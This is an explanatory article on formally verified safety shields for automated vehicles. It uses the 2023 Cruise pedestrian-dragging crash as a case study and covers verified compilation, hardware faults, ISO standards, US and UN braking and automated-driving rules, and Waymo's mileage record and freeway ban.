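On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. Koopman compiled this timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

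| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The Cruise software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
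| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 s | It comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, but she survived. One of its wheels began to spin because her body was resisting the movement, and the software reacted to this fault by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise said afterwards that its car "unavoidably struck her", but according to the engineering analysis that Koopman cites, the car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Instead, it sped up slightly for another half second.

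The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this state need not be the one with the least risk. The software started the pull-over because it had classified the collision as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software was wrong about the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. Because of these errors, the car moved on instead of making an emergency stop.

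Cruise signed an agreement accepting responsibility for a criminal charge over its reporting of the crash. According to the Department of Justice's account, which is based on that agreement, the system did not detect the pedestrian underneath the car. But Koopman notes that a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

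Requiring the car to slow down when two other road users seem about to collide nearby could have prevented the first contact. If the Cruise car had braked at a moderate 4 metres per second squared when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have stopped in about 8 metres, and it had about 23 metres before the point of impact. RSS and Cano Córdoba's parking shields would not impose this requirement, because they check the car against each road user separately. The requirement would also make the car hesitate frequently at busy intersections, where people and cars often come close to each other without colliding.

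A second specification could have prevented the dragging. It would require the car, after hitting a person or an unidentified object, to stay stationary until someone confirmed that nobody was under or touching it. A shield that kept objects it had lost track of in its set of possible states would impose much the same rule, because the pedestrian's possible positions would include the space under the car. Koopman likewise argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving again.

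Under this rule, the car blocks a lane after every suspected collision, including false alarms caused by a plastic bag or a pothole. In San Francisco, remote staff might have needed only seconds to check the side camera, though a thorough check could require someone to travel to the car. Blocking traffic for a few minutes seems acceptable on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit, but on a highway or a railway crossing, waiting could cause a second crash. The rule would need exceptions for such places, and to apply them the car must correctly identify where it is, which the Cruise car failed to do.

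## Code, standards and law for shields in service

A proof about a shield applies to a formula with exact numbers, but a vehicle runs machine code on a processor that rounds numbers, takes time to compute and occasionally fails. Before a shield goes into service, its makers have to show that the code does what the formula requires, and then convince a regulator that the whole vehicle is safe.

### When a correct formula gives the wrong answer

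Suppose a shield stores speeds in millimetres per second as 32-bit whole numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. It calculates stopping distance as v²/2b, where v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration, here 8 metres per second squared. At 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour), v² is 2.5 billion, which exceeds the limit. On most processors the result wraps round to about −1.8 billion, so the shield calculates a stopping distance of −112 metres instead of 156 and approves almost any command. Tests at ordinary speeds would not reveal the error, because it appears only above about 167 kilometres per hour.

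ModelPlex derived the check for the highway shields as a formula. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex's formulas are mathematically correct but use real arithmetic, which a computer cannot carry out without error. VeriPhy, which supplied one of the two highway shields, turns such a formula into machine code and proves each step of the translation correct.

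*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) includes a demonstration on a small wheeled robot that must not hit an obstacle. The robot may choose any speed up to V as long as its distance from the obstacle is at least ε·V, where ε is the longest time between two checks. Otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 centimetres per second and ε = 0.22 seconds, the threshold is 5.5 centimetres.

VeriPhy represents each number by a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the distance were between 5.4 and 5.6 centimetres, the check would be unknown, and the robot would stop. When a result is too large for 32 bits, VeriPhy replaces it with infinity instead of letting it wrap round. Bohrer and colleagues proved that whenever the rounded check is true, the exact formula is also true.

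### Compilers and late checks

A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can introduce errors. *Automatic Software Verification for High-Confidence Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that code generators often optimize control software, and the result may no longer satisfy conditions taken directly from the original model. VeriPhy generates the shield in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The guarantee therefore extends to the instructions the processor runs, except that the program may run out of memory and exit. If it does, something outside the program must stop the robot.

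The proof does not show that each check happens on time. The robot's control cycle took between 0.18 and 0.22 seconds, mostly because of slow software for the distance sensor. VeriPhy measures the time since the last check and reports a violation if it exceeds ε, but by then the robot may already have gone too far. In 0.3 seconds at full speed it covers 7.5 centimetres, 2 centimetres more than the threshold allows. Late execution also caused all 34 simulated drone crashes in the study by Desai and colleagues. A product needs a proven upper limit on the shield's running time on its processor, and an operating system that never delays the shield beyond that limit.

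In one test on the real robot, a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The shield took over about 4.6 centimetres from it, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres left. The proof assumes exact readings, but the distance readings could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and the sensor detected only about 94% of obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues list what users still have to trust, including the core of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written program that reads the proofs, and the arithmetic solver. The software that connects the shield to the sensors and motors also lies outside the proof, so a sensor driver that reports distances in the wrong unit could defeat the shield.

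WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that supports more kinds of model. The robot's rule is far simpler than a rule for traffic, but VeriPhy has also produced shields for a train controller and for vehicles that control their acceleration.

### Hardware faults and independence

A compiler proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction correctly. Suppose a shield stores a distance of 20 metres as 20,000 millimetres, and a stray particle flips the bit worth 32,768. The stored distance becomes 52.8 metres, and a car that should brake keeps going. Processors for safety functions therefore often have memory that can correct single flipped bits. They also often run the same program on two cores and compare the results. If the results differ, a separate circuit has to start the fallback.

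The main controller must also be unable to interfere with the shield. VeriPhy assumes that the main controller cannot write to the shield's memory, but does not prove it. A shared power supply, brake computer or sensor creates similar risks.

Suppose the main controller issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the shield misses one in 100,000 such commands. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor error that also causes the shield to miss them, one gets through about every 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often. For most cars, this shared dependence on sensors is probably a bigger problem than rounding or compiler errors.

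### What a shield adds to a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Without a shield, a manufacturer claiming that a car will not hit the vehicle in front has to argue that the neural network drives safely. A shield lets the manufacturer argue instead that the braking rule is proved, the code implements it, the brakes deliver the assumed deceleration and the sensors measure the gap accurately enough. Each of these claims is easier to check than the behaviour of a large network, though the claim about the sensors often depends on another network.

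ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may divide a D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. The shield can then meet the full D requirement, while the main controller needs only ordinary quality management. This works only if the sensors, switching logic and brakes that the shield relies on also meet level D. The standard recommends but does not require formal verification of software at its two highest levels.

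ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a vision system mistakes a pedestrian for another object. A proof about braking cannot show that such mistakes are rare, so the manufacturer needs test drives and recorded data for that part of the safety case.

For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance to limit what a complex function can do. The monitor, the switch and the recovery controller need strict evidence that they work, but the complex function needs less. An unreliable recovery manoeuvre would undermine the whole safety argument, because the aircraft uses it when the main controller has failed.

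### The US braking rule

Compliance with the US rule on automatic emergency braking depends on how a car performs on a test track. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the system to work between 10 and 145 kilometres per hour when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 kilometres per hour for pedestrians. In the tests, the car must not touch the target. The table shows the tests with a vehicle ahead.

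| Vehicle ahead | Speed of the tested car | If the driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3–0.5 g, starting 12–40 m ahead at the same speed | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

The pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins. Testers run the dark tests separately with low and high beams, and in one test a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. The car must also pass two false-alarm tests, one with a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In these tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Manufacturers may not give ordinary drivers a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

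Testers use a dry, smooth road with good grip, in clear weather, with warm brakes. The vehicle in front never brakes harder than 0.5 g. Suppose the tested car follows 12 metres behind at 80 kilometres per hour and can brake at 0.9 g. If the front car brakes at 0.5 g, the tested car can wait almost 1.5 seconds before braking and still avoid a crash. If the front car also brakes at 0.9 g, it can wait only 0.54 seconds. A system that always takes one second to start braking would pass this test but hit a car that stopped at 0.9 g. A shield that enforced the RSS distance for such a stop would keep the car further back.

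The rule therefore sets a minimum standard for crash avoidance and does not define a safe region. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the car must avoid contact, but the rule doesn't dictate when or how hard it brakes. Carmakers asked for permission to touch the target at up to 10 kilometres per hour, or to pass in only some runs, such as five of seven. NHTSA refused both requests, citing results in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 kilometres per hour rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

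Compliance is due by 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to the trouble 2025 models still had avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date still applies. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

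Carmakers are also challenging the rule in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the case had been on hold since February 2025. The dispute is about how well automatic braking must perform, because most cars already have some form of it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

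### UN rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. It requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision exceeds v/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula corresponds to braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. The limit increases with closing speed, and at 10 metres per second it is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

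For situations without such a formula, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and the regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance. In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. At the same closing speed, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision. In the other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, the driver anticipates danger and starts braking gently before a crash is imminent.

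These models separate crashes that a system should prevent from those it may fail to prevent. They serve as a benchmark for tests and simulations, so they don't establish that a car can always stop. Engineers could still use the same numbers in a shield's specification.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its newer rules, which cover fully automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties: a global technical regulation, which countries carry over into their own law, and a draft regulation for approving vehicles, provisionally numbered 185. The United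 Nations (2026) received the draft from the treaty's committee on 28 July 2026 and will treat it as adopted unless countries block it within six months of being notified, so it was not yet binding in early December.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the global regulation, which requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles after sale. Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and safety case than on pass-or-fail tests.

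None of these rules requires a formal proof. Under the US braking rule, only the track result counts, so a proof doesn't help a manufacturer comply. A safety case under the new UN rules can include a proof, which makes those rules the most favorable to shields so far. But an assessor who accepts the proof must still consider whether its assumptions hold on real roads, and manufacturers may rely on other evidence instead.

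### Shields in products

Mobileye has the clearest claim to using a formally derived layer in road vehicles, because it describes RSS as the safety layer of its own driving software. But the proof by Strauss and Mitsch covers only the rule, and Mobileye does not appear to have published a proof of the code in its products.

Nvidia introduced a similar rule, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It assigns every road user a safety manoeuvre, such as braking, and calculates the space they would sweep through while performing it. The car must not act in a way that makes these spaces overlap. Nvidia published the mathematics, but this does not show that a particular production car enforces the rule. Nvidia's newer software runs a learned driving system in parallel with a conventional safety system. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but running two systems in parallel does not prove that either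 is safe.

Shields are more established outside road traffic, for example in robot arms that work beside people and in Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS has been successful in service, but engineers gained confidence in it mainly through test flights, so it is not an example of a proof carried through to the machine code.

### Mileage and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, supports its safety claims mainly with its driving record. In a 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, it found that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the distance is large, and unlike a proof about a model, the crash count includes failures of every kind, from missed pedestrians to faulty brakes.

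Mileage is weaker evidence about rarer events. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, this would establish with 99% confidence only that the rate was below 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, while the US average for all driving is roughly 1.2. Waymo's result is also an average over many roads and software versions, so a problem that occurs only in certain places may not be visible in it.

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California on 5 November 2026 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the Highway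 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Crash statistics leave out incidents without a collision. A braking shield would probably not have stopped the car from entering an empty closed lane, because a car that keeps a safe distance from everything satisfies the rule "never hit anything". A specification could forbid entering closed lanes, but the shield would then depend on the car recognizing cones, signs and officers' signals, and only tests and driving experience can show how reliably it does so.

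A proof is most useful for events too rare or dangerous to test in traffic. The highway-driving network tested by Prebet and colleagues never crashed in ordinary traffic, but it almost always crashed when cars ahead made emergency stops and its own brakes were weak. Ordinary driving might include few such combinations, while their braking proof covers all of them within its model.

If Waymo updates the software its cars use to recognize construction zones, its earlier miles become weaker evidence about the new version, and it will need further tests and freeway driving to show that the change works. A proved braking shield would keep its guarantee after the same update if the shield's code, the timing, the brakes and the accuracy of the measured distances stayed within the limits assumed in the proof. Engineers would have to check the accuracy of the distances again, because the update changes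 how the car interprets its sensor data.
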